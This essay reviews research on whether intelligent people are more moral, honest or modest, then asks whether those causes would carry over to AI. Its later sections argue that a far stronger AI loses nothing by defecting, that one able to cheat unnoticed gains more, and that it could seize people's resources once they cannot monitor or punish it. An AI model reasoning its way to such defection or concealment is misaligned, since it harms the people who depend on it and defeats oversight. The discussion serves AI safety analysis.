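The link between intelligence and morality is not well established. *Intelligence and Moral Development* (2025), a review of research going back to 1941, criticises many of the studies for how they chose participants and how they determined who was intelligent. Such choices can easily create a false result. For instance, researchers who compare pupils at a selective school with pupils elsewhere can't separate the effect of intelligence from the effect of the school. The psychologists Beißert and Hasselhorn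 found no link between intelligence and moral development in children.

The review suggests that a bright person might reason badly about morality because they can't apply principles they never learned. It borrows the term "mindware" for rules and habits of thought that people have to learn, as they learn arithmetic. For example, children have to learn that a bad outcome doesn't always mean somebody did wrong, and that an equal share isn't always a fair one. General ability may help them learn such principles.

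People can also pick up bad mindware. The review retells the case of Mac, a young man in a juvenile corrections centre who swore at a staff member for trying to inspect his bag, which held photographs of his grandmother that he was afraid of losing. The other young men in his group understood his fear, but pointed out that he had thought only of himself and had assumed the worst about a woman who was following the rules. An intelligence test would not detect either kind of mistake.

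#### Sacrificing one to save five

Other researchers study the verdicts people reach. In a sacrificial dilemma, a person can save several lives only by killing someone, as when a runaway trolley will hit five people unless somebody diverts it towards one. Consequentialists judge an act by its results and would generally sacrifice the one. Deontologists believe that some acts violate rights or duties even when they do more good than harm, and many would refuse.

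According to a prominent theory, people reject the sacrifice because of a quick emotional reaction and accept it when slower, deliberate reasoning overrides that reaction. If so, people who are better at reasoning should accept it more often. *Bright mind, moral mind?* (Bostyn, De Keersmaecker and colleagues, 2019) tested this in three studies with 675 people in total. Belgian students solved as many logic problems as they could in twelve minutes, while North Americans recruited online took a short vocabulary test. All participants also judged a series of dilemmas.

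Intelligence was almost unrelated to approving of the sacrifice (a correlation of −.02) or giving the deontological answer (.04). The data favoured no link over the expected positive one by about seven to one. However, the results varied considerably between the three studies, and Bostyn and colleagues caution that choices about imaginary trolleys may be simpler than real moral decisions, which involve uncertainty and have consequences for the person who makes them.

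On these dilemmas, more intelligent people were no more likely to favour either answer. This bears on the hope that more intelligent people will at least tend to agree about morality. A correlation in either direction wouldn't have shown that they are more moral, because philosophers still disagree about which answer is right.

### Moral values

Researchers can also ask people directly how much morality matters to them. *People with higher cognitive ability have weaker moral foundations, new study finds* (Dolan, 2025) describes two studies in which Michael Zakharin and Timothy Bates did this with British adults. Their questionnaire was based on moral foundations theory, which holds that moral judgements rest on six kinds of intuition. Two of these, care and equality, are about protecting individuals and treating them fairly. The others are proportionality (people should get what they deserve),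 loyalty, authority and purity.

In the first study, 463 people took tests of verbal, numerical and abstract reasoning about two weeks after filling in the questionnaire. In the second, 857 people did both in one session. Zakharin and Bates published their hypotheses for the second study in advance. One was that intelligence would strengthen every moral foundation. Another was that more intelligent people would care more about individuals and less about loyalty, authority and purity, roughly as one would expect if intelligence made people more liberal.

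Neither was correct. In both studies, the more intelligent participants gave less weight to all six moral foundations, including care and equality. The effects were modest but nearly the same in both samples and for men and women.

Taken at face value, this counts against the idea that intelligence makes people care more about morality. Zakharin and Bates suggest that analytical people may be less inclined to trust their moral intuitions, or may feel them less strongly. But intelligent people may instead be more likely to qualify general statements. Someone who values loyalty but can think of several occasions on which it would be wrong may well endorse it less strongly on a questionnaire than someone who can think of none. This might also explain why intelligent Swedes described themselves as more altruistic while intelligent Britons gave less weight to care, since the Swedes were describing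 their own behaviour and the Britons were rating a moral principle.

### Why the results differ

These findings conflict only if they measure the same thing. A tax lawyer who has never hit anyone and gives to famine relief every month might also think that loyalty and authority are overrated, and be unable to decide about the trolley problem. In the Swedish registers she would count as an unusually good citizen. On the British questionnaire she might score below average, and we couldn't judge her morals from her answers to the dilemmas. People like her are not odd, and a population with many of them would produce all of these results at once.

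For most purposes, people's conduct matters more than their moral opinions, but it is poor evidence of moral motivation. A man may refrain from robbery only because he foresees prison, and intelligence would help him foresee it whether or not it made him care about the victim. Charitable giving is more informative because there is no legal penalty for keeping one's money. It therefore matters that much of the link between intelligence and giving remained in the comparison between twins, even though the effect is small in absolute terms.

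All these measures also depend on somebody's idea of good behaviour, and conventional ideas can be wrong. Frisell mentions a 1936 study of delinquents that treated one boy's unrepentant homosexuality as proof of his delinquency. Under a cruel law, people with clean records may have done the most harm. This objection is weak against the Swedish figures on violence, since almost any moral view condemns robbery and assault, but it is much stronger against the questionnaire. Someone who thinks purity and authority have no place in morality would count weaker support for them as progress, but would find it harder to welcome weaker support for care.

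Psychopaths might help to separate the effects of intelligence from those of caring about others. They lack empathy and remorse, so intelligence can't influence their behaviour through concern for their victims. Frisell and colleagues mention clinical studies suggesting that more intelligent people with psychopathic personalities may be more prone to violence, the reverse of the usual pattern. They doubt that this much affects the figures for the population as a whole. But if the clinical studies are right, the association between intelligence and peaceful behaviour depends on motives that most people have and psychopaths lack.

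## Are more intelligent people more honest and more modest?

Honesty is harder to study than crime or charity because most lies leave no record and dishonest people can lie when asked about their honesty. The best evidence therefore comes from experiments that tempt people to cheat. In some of these, more intelligent people cheated less, but in others they cheated more or there was no link. Intelligence is almost unrelated to how honest or modest people appear on questionnaires.

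### Lying about a die

*Lies in Disguise* (Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi, 2008) introduced a simple test of honesty. Each participant rolls a die in private and is paid according to the number they report. Nobody can prove that a particular person lied, since anyone who claims a six may really have rolled one. But if sixty people roll a fair die, about ten should get a six, so if twenty claim one, about ten of them are probably lying. Experimenters can also compare groups, for example by checking whether people with low test scores report higher numbers than people with high ones.

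Ruffle and Tobol (2016), in *Clever Enough to Tell the Truth*, ran the die experiment on Israeli army bases. Soldiers could leave the base half an hour earlier on Thursday for each point they reported, so reporting a six instead of a one gained them two and a half hours. The 427 soldiers all had an army entrance score between 41 and 56, and a score of 52 made them eligible for officer training. Those who scored 52 or more reported an average of 3.5, the average expected from honest reports. Those below 52 reported an average of 4.21, which gave them about 21 minutes each that they hadn't earned. The difference is equivalent to a correlation of about .22, a medium effect. The link between entrance score and willingness to lie is probably stronger, because the luck of the die adds noise to every report.

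However, the entrance score may directly measure honesty as well as intelligence. A third of a man's score comes from an interview in which the interviewer looks for signs of lying, and the written exams repeat some questions in different words to see whether the answers agree. Soldiers who hoped to become officers also had a reputation to protect, since their comrades could see who left early.

To deal with these problems, Ruffle and Tobol repeated the experiment with cash rewards for 156 civilians at a Jerusalem shopping mall. They gave participants a test of visual patterns and the cognitive reflection test, which has three questions with tempting wrong answers. One well-known question asks what a ball costs if a bat and ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think of ten cents, but the answer is five. Of those who got no questions right,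 41.5% claimed to have rolled a six, compared with 7.7% of those who got all three right. The pattern test gave a similar result, with claims of a six falling from 47.5% among the lowest scorers to about 11% among the highest.

Honest people would report a six 16.7% of the time, so the ablest civilians reported too few. *The Independent* suggested that clever people might tell smaller lies because these are easier to believe. The civilian results give this some support. About half of those with the top two scores on the pattern test reported a four or a five, compared with the third expected from honest reports. They seem to have lied too, but less greedily than the others.

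This explanation works less well for the soldiers. Small lies would still have raised the high scorers' average above 3.5, unless other high scorers reported less than they rolled. A few may have done so. Only 25 of the 206 high scorers reported a six, when about 34 should have rolled one, and a soldier who rolled a six might have called it a five to avoid looking like a cheat.

Ruffle and Tobol believe that intelligent people are better at thinking through the costs of a lie. IZA, the German labour research institute that published their working paper, describes these costs as the risk of being caught later and damage to one's self-image as an honest person. If this is right, some of the honesty Ruffle and Tobol measured was instrumental, and the same people might lie when they saw no cost. But fear of detection can't be the only thing that keeps people honest, because IZA also describes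 a telephone experiment in Germany in which people could lie with almost no risk of discovery, and hardly anyone seems to have done so.

Other experiments have had mixed results on whether intelligence predicts honesty. Ruffle and Tobol cite one by Gino and Ariely in which neither the cognitive reflection test nor a vocabulary test predicted dishonesty. In another, by Fosgaard and colleagues, people who did better on the cognitive reflection test were more likely to cheat.

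#### Lying for a good cause

*Understanding the Link between Intelligence and Lying* (2021), a working paper, reported that people with high scores on a pattern test were honest when the money from a die roll went to them, but their reluctance to lie disappeared when it went to charity. If they simply disliked lying more than other people do, it shouldn't matter much who gained, so they seem to have been avoiding selfishness more than lying itself.

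The conclusions were much weaker by the time the research reached a journal. *Is there a link between intelligence and lying?* (2023) added a "mind game", a task in which people make a choice in their heads and report it later, so nobody can check whether they are lying. It found "some evidence" that people lie more for charity, and only "limited evidence" that intelligent people in particular do so. Its summary no longer mentions that high scorers were honest when they stood to gain. The later version is safer to rely on, and it leaves open whether intelligent people treat lying for charity differently from anyone else.

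### Cheating at school

Much older research found the strongest link between intelligence and honesty. In the 1920s, the American psychologists Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie and steal. Leveque (1966), in *The Interrelationship of Cheating, IQ, Grades, Family Socioeconomic Level, and Teacher Rating*, reports their results on cheating for 3,000 of them. Cheating was recorded for 82% of children with IQs below 60, compared with 46% of those with IQs from 90 to 109, about 30% from 110 to 139, and 21% from 140 up.

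Hartshorne and May's best estimate of the correlation between intelligence and deception was −.50 to −.60, which is stronger than the link between height and weight. It is so strong partly because it refers to a theoretical combination of all their tests. Any single test is a poor measure of a child's honesty. When Gross tested schoolchildren twice, a week apart, two-thirds of those who cheated did so on only one of the two days. Averaging over many tests removes much of this inconsistency, so it produces a stronger correlation than a single test would.

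A more serious problem with studying cheating in school is that a child who already knows the answers gains nothing by copying them, so able children may cheat less only because they have less need to. Leveque describes a 1941 study by Drake in which no college student with an A cheated, compared with 4% of B students and 75% of D students. Drake took this to mean that students cheat in proportion to their needs. Rolling a die avoids this problem because being clever doesn't help anyone roll a six. That makes the modern experiments better evidence about honesty, even though their results are weaker and less consistent. Some early studies of college students also found no link between intelligence and cheating.

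### Being good at lying

An intelligent person may be less willing to lie but better at it. To deceive someone on purpose, a person has to understand that others can hold false beliefs. This understanding is part of what psychologists call "theory of mind", the ability to reason about what others think and want, which children develop gradually.

Developmental psychologists study lying by telling a child not to peek at a toy, leaving the room, and then asking whether the child peeked. Most young children peek. In a 2008 experiment, Victoria Talwar and Kang Lee found that children who understood that other people can hold false beliefs were more likely to deny peeking. Those who could also work out what one person thinks another believes were better at keeping up the lie when the adult asked what the toy might be. So a child's first convincing lie is partly a sign of cognitive progress. The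 children who told the truth were not necessarily more honest, since some may not yet have known how to lie.

Adults show a similar skill when they apply for jobs. Many employers use personality tests, and an applicant who wants to fake one has to work out which answers the employer wants. Schilling, Becker and colleagues (2021), in *The relationship between cognitive ability and personality scores*, reasoned that intelligent applicants should be better at this, so more intelligent people should get more desirable scores when a job is at stake, but not when they have no reason to fake. They found this pattern across 66 studies with 46,265 participants.

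The effect is small when people apply for real jobs. For conscientiousness, a trait that most employers want, the correlation was only about .08. Schilling and colleagues expected a stronger link in laboratory studies, where researchers ask everyone to fake, because real applicants differ in how much they want to. They did find that the setting made a difference. The researchers also inferred faking from a pattern of correlations, without catching anyone in a lie. Intelligent applicants might, for example, have been keener to get the jobs.

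A person can have this skill without being inclined to use it. An honest applicant who sees what the employer wants to hear may still answer truthfully. But if intelligence does make people better liars, the most intelligent liars will be the hardest to catch, and an observer may wrongly conclude that intelligent people are more honest.

### What people say about themselves

*Personality and Intelligence* (Anglim, Dunlop and colleagues, 2022) combined 272 samples of people who had taken an intelligence test and filled in a standard personality questionnaire, 162,636 people in all. Honesty-Humility correlated with intelligence at .02 among the 32,165 who had answered the HEXACO questions on it. By Funder and Ozer's rule of thumb, about 51 of every 100 people in the more intelligent half of the population would also be in the upper half for Honesty-Humility.

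The table breaks the trait into its four parts and adds results from another questionnaire, the NEO, and from research on three unpleasant traits that psychologists call the "dark triad".

| Trait | Correlation with intelligence | People |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty-Humility (HEXACO) | .02 | 32,165 |
| Sincerity | .00 | 29,846 |
| Fairness | .01 | 29,846 |
| Greed avoidance | .06 | 29,846 |
| Modesty | .01 | 29,846 |
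| Straightforwardness (NEO) | −.01 | 28,635 |
| Modesty (NEO) | −.08 | 28,635 |
| Psychopathy | −.08 | 34,253 |
| Machiavellianism | .02 | 1,901 |
| Narcissism | .02 | 2,634 |

Nearly all of these are effectively zero, and none reaches Funder and Ozer's threshold for a small effect. The samples for most of the traits are too large for chance to have hidden an important link.

The greater worry is that the questionnaires may not measure honesty at all, since all the HEXACO and NEO data are self-reported. About two-thirds of the people who answered the Honesty-Humility questions were applying for jobs in Australia, so they had good reason to make themselves look honest. If intelligent applicants fake better, this should have raised the correlation between intelligence and Honesty-Humility. But Anglim and colleagues found that correlations between personality and intelligence tended to be lower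 when people had something at stake, which doesn't fit well with the findings of Schilling and colleagues.

Ruffle and Tobol also asked their participants how honest they were, and the answers didn't predict what they reported about the die. They asked the civilians much the same question twice in different words, and 18% contradicted themselves. More than half of these people claimed in one answer that they always told the truth and in the other that they only sometimes did. The HEXACO has many more questions and is probably a better measure, but the result shows how unreliable people's descriptions of their own honesty may be. An intelligent person could also be more honest than average but get an average score because they remember and admit to lies that other people would have forgotten.

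#### Evil geniuses

Besides psychopathy, the dark triad includes Machiavellianism and narcissism. Machiavellians manipulate others and have no firm moral standards, while narcissists feel superior and want to dominate. In *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad–Intelligence Connection*, O'Boyle and colleagues (2013) tested two hypotheses about how these traits relate to intelligence and found no consistent support for either across 48 samples. According to the "evil genius" hypothesis, people with these traits are more intelligent than average, since they tend to manipulate others, which seems to take some intelligence. According to the "compensatory" hypothesis, less intelligent people manipulate others to make up for their disadvantage.

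*General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, a later analysis of 143 studies, reached much the same conclusion and is the source of the figures in the table. It also separated aspects of psychopathy. Impulsiveness, thrill-seeking and criminality were associated with slightly lower intelligence, while superficial charm, grandiosity and manipulativeness were unrelated to it. Most of these studies used a checklist that a trained assessor fills in, so they don't depend on psychopaths describing themselves accurately. But the checklist counts a person's criminal history, so part of the small negative correlation may just reflect the link between intelligence and crime.

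Psychopathy and intelligence had a stronger correlation, −.32, when the researcher pooled the original data from seven of the studies, with 966 people. The separate studies may have shown weaker links because each covered a narrow range of people. Still, seven studies that happened to have data available are a less reliable guide than over a hundred studies, and other researchers who corrected for narrow samples got results close to the smaller figure.

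Intelligent people are about as likely to be manipulative as anyone else. This counts equally against treating intelligence as a sign of good character and against the popular idea that very clever people are sinister.

### Modesty

The modesty scores in the table reflect how people present themselves, and their correlations with intelligence are near zero. The two questionnaires disagree slightly, perhaps because modesty is hard to separate from accuracy. A chess champion who says she plays better than nearly everyone she meets may lose points for modesty even though she is right. Accurate answers will therefore sometimes make an able person look less modest than a less able one. The HEXACO puts more weight on whether people feel entitled to special treatment, which has less to do with ability, and its modesty correlation is only .01.

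#### Do people know how intelligent they are?

Calibrated confidence requires people to judge their own abilities well. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (Patzl, Oberleiter and Pietschnig, 2024) combined 115 samples totalling 36,833 people who had both rated their own intelligence and taken a test. Self-ratings and test scores correlated at .30, so people have only a rough idea of how they compare with others. They judged their numerical ability more accurately, and students judged themselves more accurately than the general public did.

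This correlation doesn't show whether people are overconfident, because it would stay the same if everyone added twenty points to their estimate of their own IQ. Patzl and colleagues mention evidence that women underestimate their intelligence, and point out that this kind of error need not affect the correlation either.

In Ruffle and Tobol's study, 97 soldiers gave the wrong figure for their army entrance score, and 92 of them gave one that was too high, by about two points on average. But they handed their written answers to a member of their own unit, so some may have known their real score and been boasting. That would be a failure to present themselves modestly, or a failure of honesty, rather than poor calibration.

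The best-known claim about ability and overconfidence is the Dunning-Kruger effect, named after the psychologists David Dunning and Justin Kruger. In 1999, they gave students tests of humour, grammar and logic and asked them how well they had done. The students in the bottom quarter had on average done better than only 12% of the others, but thought they had done better than 62%. The best students slightly underestimated themselves. Kruger and Dunning argued that incompetent people fail to notice how badly they are doing because noticing takes the same skills as doing well.

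Critics reply that the same pattern would appear even if everyone were equally bad at judging themselves. Suppose people overestimate their IQ by ten points on average, and their self-estimates vary as much as real IQs do and correlate with them at .30, the correlation Patzl and colleagues found. Each group's average self-estimate would then be 110 + 0.3 × (the group's average real IQ − 100).

| Real IQ | Average self-estimate | Average error |
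|---|---|---|
| 70 | 101 | 31 too high |
| 100 | 110 | 10 too high |
| 130 | 119 | 11 too low |

In the example, the least intelligent people look very overconfident and the most intelligent look modest, even though neither group has worse insight into its own ability. The pattern appears because everyone's guess is drawn towards the same above-average score, and people at the bottom are furthest below it. Chance errors in the test exaggerate the pattern, since some people score low because they had a bad day.

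If less able people have less insight into their own ability, their self-estimates should be more scattered than those of able people, or should follow their real scores less closely. Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski looked for both signs in 2020, using the self-estimates and test scores of 929 people, and found neither. This counts against Kruger and Dunning's explanation, at least for general intelligence, the ability most relevant here. People with low scores still overestimate themselves the most, so an employer who asks applicants to rate their own ability will be misled most by the weakest ones.

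#### Admitting that one may be wrong

Psychologists use the term "intellectual humility" for a willingness to accept that one's beliefs may be mistaken. It is related to calibrated confidence, but someone can be well calibrated about trivia questions and still refuse to reconsider their politics. Studies have given mixed results on whether more intelligent people have more of it. Most of these studies rely on questionnaires, which are especially ill-suited to this trait because people who overestimate their own open-mindedness will get high scores.

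Anglim and colleagues found some of their strongest correlations with intelligence for similar-sounding traits. Openness to ideas correlated at .25, and openness to values, which includes a readiness to question conventional views, at .16. But openness to ideas is mainly about enjoying intellectual activity, and a person may enjoy arguments because they always expect to win them.

#### Being content with enough

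Greed avoidance, a lack of interest in wealth, luxury and status, is the closest the questionnaires come to measuring restraint in aims. It was the only part of Honesty-Humility with a detectable link to intelligence, and the correlation was very weak, at .06. Intelligent people also tend to earn more, and it is easier to say that money doesn't matter when one has plenty of it. Someone who cares nothing for luxury may still have a boundless ambition to prove theorems or spread a religion. The NEO's achievement-striving scale had a correlation of −.02 with intelligence, so more intelligent people described themselves as about as driven as anyone else.

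## Why do these traits go together in people, and would the causes carry over to a machine?

Intelligent people commit fewer recorded crimes than others, and in Sweden they also give more to charity. In *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a chapter of his 2007 book *Beyond AI*, Hall treats the crime figures as one sign that very intelligent machines could be morally better than people. He argues that lying, cheating and stealing benefit an agent only in the short run, and that smarter agents are more likely to understand this and act on it.

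Hall thinks machines would also have advantages that clever people lack. A machine with no fixed lifespan can't expect to die before anyone finds out what it did. It could read all of moral philosophy and game theory. It could keep track of far more partners than a person can, so a cheat would soon run out of victims. Its builders could leave out anger, sexual jealousy and the deference to authority that lets people do terrible things on orders.

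He doesn't claim that intelligence is enough. He describes an AI without a conscience as a superhuman psychopath, thinks somebody will almost certainly build one, and expects the first corporate AIs to be selfish. He advises starting with traits that a self-improving machine would want to keep, such as an understanding of economics and the ability to give guarantees that others can trust.

Muehlhauser and Helm reply in a single sentence that the link between IQ and crime may come from human minds and social systems. They don't say which features of either they mean, but whether the link would carry over to machines depends on those features. If intelligent people behave better because of reasoning that any capable agent would do, capable machines would behave better too.

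### Possible causes in people

One possible cause is foresight, including the fear of prison. Foresight is part of intelligence, and any powerful optimiser would have plenty of it.

People also need self-control to act on what they foresee. *Violence Under Control* summarises an influential theory that crime stems from low self-control and that most offenders act on immediate benefits without thinking much about the risks. This fits a pattern Frisell and colleagues mention: the link with IQ appears stronger for violent and repeated offences, since violence is often impulsive. But self-control also depends on upbringing. In *The serial mediation effects of parent-child relationships on juvenile delinquency*, a Chinese study, young people who got on better with their parents had more self-control and were less delinquent.

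An optimiser has no temper to lose, so it wouldn't need self-control, and it wouldn't commit the many violent acts that people commit in anger. However, a person with excellent self-control and no scruples still commits crimes when the expected gain outweighs the risk, and so would an optimiser.

Schooling and work might also explain part of the human pattern. *Neurobiological Correlates in Forensic Assessment*, a review, suggests that people with low IQs do worse at school, which may lead to exclusion, poverty and then antisocial behaviour. Someone who does well at school usually has a salary and career to lose. But the link from poverty to crime looks weak. *Assessing Patterns of Anti-Social and Risky Behaviour in the Millennium Cohort Study* cites a 1978 analysis of 35 studies that found an average effect of only −.09 for social class.

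The evidence on schooling is hard to interpret. The link between IQ and delinquency shrinks when researchers adjust for school performance, which suggests that school is part of the explanation. But Frisell and colleagues warn that the adjustment is misleading unless school performance itself causes the difference in behaviour. An impulsive boy might fail his exams and steal cars without either causing the other. He might also score badly on the intelligence test because he played truant or didn't try.

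Intelligence helps people make use of schools and jobs, but their society has to provide those schools and jobs. A machine's nearest equivalent to schooling is its training, and its developers decide what the training rewards. A machine could also have lawful opportunities, and one that can easily buy what it needs has less reason to steal it. But ability improves unlawful opportunities too, so a brilliant accountant can both earn more and embezzle more than a mediocre one.

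Most people also hold back out of sympathy, because they dislike hurting others. *Dark Triad Psychopathy Outperforms Self-Control in Predicting Antisocial Outcomes* found that psychopathy predicted antisocial outcomes better than poor self-control did. But psychopathy is almost unrelated to intelligence, so differences in sympathy can't explain much of why intelligent people offend less. Intelligence may still do little to restrain people who have no sympathy at all.

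Human sympathy evolved, and Hall cites brain research suggesting that consideration for other people's feelings keeps developing until the age of twenty. A machine would have sympathy only if its builders or its training put it there. Hall accepts this but sees it as an opportunity, because he thinks evolution makes babies selfish in case they are born somewhere brutal, while a machine could start out nice and learn selfishness only if it had to.

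Finally, people depend on their reputations, and some of their concern for them seems to be automatic. Hall describes an experiment at Newcastle University in which psychologists hung a picture above the price list where colleagues paid for coffee on trust. They collected nearly three times as much money in weeks when the picture showed a pair of eyes as in weeks when it showed flowers. Presumably nobody believed the picture could see them, and a machine would have no reason to respond to it unless its builders had copied this human quirk.

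But any agent that will need partners later also has a rational reason to protect its reputation. This is the cause that machines would be most likely to share, and economists have tested it by having people play the same game repeatedly.

### When cooperation pays

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. This table gives your points in the version that most of the experiments below used. Your partner faces the same payoffs.

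| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 48 | 12 |
| You defect | 50 | 25 |

If you play only once, you do better by defecting, whatever your partner does. But if you both defect, you get 25 each instead of the 48 each you would get by cooperating.

Now suppose that after each round there is some chance, δ, of another round with the same partner. Your partner cooperates until you defect, and then never cooperates again. By defecting you gain 50 − 48 = 2 points now, but in every later round you get 25 instead of 48, a loss of 23. The average number of later rounds is δ/(1 − δ), so cooperation is worth at least as much as defection when

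23 × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2, which simplifies to δ ≥ (50 − 48)/(50 − 25) = 0.08.

Even a selfish player should therefore keep cooperating if there is at least an 8% chance of another round. At a 75% chance, three more rounds follow on average, so defecting gains 2 points now but loses 69 later.

This assumes that you know your partner is willing to cooperate. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, also consider a player who thinks the partner is equally likely to cooperate in this way or to always defect. Cooperation then requires at least a 0.39 chance of another round. They found that meeting even this stricter condition did not guarantee cooperation among New York University students. In some sessions, cooperation declined as players gained experience.

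The payoffs also determine how much trust a player needs to cooperate. A player who opens with cooperation loses 13 points if the partner always defects (scoring 12 instead of 25). If the partner is a cooperator, the player gains an average of 67 points when the chance of another round is 75%, but only 21 when it is 50%. Opening with cooperation is therefore worth trying if the partner is at least 16% likely to be a cooperator in the longer game, or 38% likely in the shorter one.

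### Abler groups cooperate more

*Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2019) tested whether intelligence helps people get these benefits. The researchers' 2016 working paper describes the experiments, which involved 792 students at the University of Warwick. In the main one, students took a test of visual patterns, then returned two days later to play the game with others who had similar scores. The researchers didn't tell them how the groups were chosen. After each round, a pair had a 75% chance of playing another, and when a match ended, everyone got a new partner.

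At first, the two groups cooperated about equally often, but the gap between them grew over the session until the high scorers cooperated 80 to 90% of the time and the low scorers only about 40%. The high scorers earned more as a result.

The low scorers were more likely to defect just after both players had cooperated, giving up a profitable arrangement for two extra points. Proto and colleagues compare this to "goal neglect", in which people can state a rule but fail to apply it. The high scorers were more consistent and, if anything, quicker to punish a partner who defected. In another game, where nobody could gain by breaking a successful arrangement, the two groups cooperated equally well.

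The high scorers didn't seem to be kinder. When asked afterwards whether they cooperated because it was right or because it felt nice, the two groups gave similar answers. The researchers also sorted students by agreeableness, a personality trait that includes altruism and trust. The more agreeable students at first cooperated about 10% more often, but most of the difference later disappeared. *Facing the Grim Truth*, in which people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against robots, also separates skill from inclination. Cognitive differences predicted how well people played, while other traits predicted a lasting bias towards cooperating.

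These results support Hall. Intelligence made people cooperate more by helping them stick to a strategy that benefited them, with no sign of better motives. Muehlhauser and Helm are therefore wrong if they mean that nothing behind good human behaviour would carry over to machines. The calculation behind the 0.08 doesn't involve brains or upbringing, and a capable machine could do it perfectly.

But when Proto and colleagues reduced the chance of another round to 50%, the high scorers in three of four sessions cooperated about as rarely as low scorers. Cooperation could still have been profitable, since 50% is well above both 8% and 39%, but it needed more trust. Defecting in a laboratory game is also at most a minor wrong, so the experiment is better evidence about foresight than about morality.

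### Knowing that one's partner is weaker

People rarely deal only with those of similar ability. In *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2022), 214 people in Heidelberg played the same game in groups of either similar or mixed ability. In mixed groups, low scorers learned to cooperate more and earned more than they did among themselves. High scorers earned less, and became less willing to resume cooperation after a partner had defected. Cooperation and earnings were higher overall in the mixed groups, so most people would have reason to prefer them, although the ablest would have reason to keep to themselves.

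Players in that experiment didn't know how clever their partners were. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, 2023), 100 people played the prisoner's dilemma, again with a 75% chance of another round. In half the sessions, a diagram showed players their own test score and roughly what their partner had scored.

When players could see the scores, the odds that the more able player in a pair would open with cooperation fell by almost 80%, which corresponds to a fall of about 12.5 percentage points in the chance of cooperating. The effect was stronger when the scores were further apart. The weaker players changed their behaviour less, and as a result earned about 2.3 points less in the opening round of a match.

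The more able players may have expected their partners to make mistakes, or to keep cooperating whatever happened, but they gained nothing significant by defecting. Cooperating was worthwhile if a partner had just a 16% chance of being a cooperator, and the chance was surely higher than that. In a 2021 draft of the paper, Lambrecht and colleagues say that the more able players eventually learned this and went back to cooperating about as much as people who hadn't seen any scores.

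Lambrecht and colleagues also used a game in which two players earn nothing unless they agree on one of two outcomes, each of which favours one of them. When the less favoured player got 25 points and the other got 48, more able players who knew they were more able insisted more often on the outcome that favoured them. When the less favoured player got only 12, they no longer did so. The researchers suspect that weaker players were less willing to give in for so little, so pushing them was pointless. If so, the more able players held back because they expected the others to resist.

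### An agent far stronger than its partners

In all these experiments, the weaker player could punish as hard as the stronger one. A student with a low test score could cut the best player in the room from 48 points to 25 by pressing a button. Outside the laboratory, a much stronger agent might lose very little when a weaker one stops cooperating.

The formula shows how much this matters. Suppose a strong player still gets 48 from mutual cooperation and 50 from cheating a cooperator, but can get more than 25 on its own once cooperation ends.

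| What the strong player gets per round after cooperation ends | Smallest chance of another round at which cooperation pays |
|---|---|
| 25 | 0.08 |
| 40 | 0.20 |
| 45 | 0.40 |
| 47 | 0.67 |
| 48 or more | Never pays |

In the last row, even a machine that expected to live for ever would have no selfish reason to cooperate. Patience makes an agent give more weight to later losses, but defecting here causes none. An agent that can cheat without its partner noticing does even better, since the partner keeps cooperating and the agent can collect 50 every time. The foresight that kept the Warwick students cooperating would then lead the agent to defect.

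*Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (Cannon, 2010) reports a talk in which Joshua Fox made the same point in general terms. Fox called benevolence "instrumental" when it results from other people's ability to monitor, punish and reward, and he argued that people may have no such ability over a superintelligence. Hall partly concedes this, writing that AIs might differ in ability far more than humans do, which could remove the evolutionary pressure to return favours.

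Hall replies that even a vastly superior machine would gain by trading with people. Suppose that in an hour you can make eight widgets or four doohickeys, while your neighbour Joe can make only one of either. You spend an eight-hour day making widgets, Joe spends his making doohickeys, and you give him twelve widgets for his eight doohickeys. You end up with goods that would have taken you eight and a half hours to make alone, so you save half an hour. Joe's twelve widgets would have taken him twelve hours, so he saves four. Economists call this comparative advantage, and it holds however much better than Joe you are.

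It shows that trading with Joe is better than ignoring him, but not that it is better than taking his workshop. Hall expects machines to reproduce by copying their programs. If you could install a copy of yourself at Joe's bench for almost nothing, you would gain eight hours of your own work a day, sixteen times what you save by trading. Hall himself points out that any agent would rather use a resource for its own goals than leave it to someone with different ones. Trade protects Joe only if taking his workshop would be hard or risky, for example because he or the police would defend it.

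### Machines among machines

The police are important to Hall's case because weak people often hold strong ones to their agreements with the help of a stronger power. A customer can win a lawsuit against a company thousands of times richer because the company has to obey the court. Similarly, other machines might still constrain a machine that could overpower any human.

Hall thinks machines would be good at disciplining one another. They could share detailed records of how each had behaved, and the honest ones could form groups that refused to deal with cheats. Some might prove in advance that they would keep a promise, perhaps by opening their programs to inspection, which no human can do. Their partners could then trust them even if they would never meet again. He also points out that an agent with interests of its own is easier to control than one without, because others can offer it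 things it wants or threaten things it values.

Whether this would work depends largely on how many powerful machines there are and how quickly they appear. Hall expects many AIs with different goals, and about a decade between the first truly general ones and machines significantly more capable than people. Muehlhauser and Helm discuss a single superoptimiser for simplicity, but acknowledge that several machines might compete for years, with results that could be even harder to predict. Hall's argument is a good one if many machines of similar strength need one another. But if one machine becomes far stronger than all people and all other machines, the last row of the table applies and reputation gives no protection.

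However, machines could be completely honest with one another and still treat people badly. A group that shares its records and punishes cheating will protect its members, but people would benefit only if the machines also punished one another for cheating people. The machines might do this if they still needed something from people or cared what happened to them.

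## Can any level of intelligence be combined with any final goal?

A machine that needs nothing from people will treat them well only if its final goals give it a reason to. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that nearly every combination of intelligence and final goal is possible. If he is right, people can't rely on a machine's intelligence to ensure that its goals are decent. A superintelligent machine could have the goal of curing disease, or its only goal could be to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines.

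### What Bostrom claims

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding the means to an end. He avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers think certain goals are irrational in themselves. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about pain in the ordinary way, except that he doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight headache on Wednesday, although when Tuesday came he would suffer like anyone else. Parfit thought such a man irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man might still be very good at planning how to get what he wants, even if his preferences are irrational.

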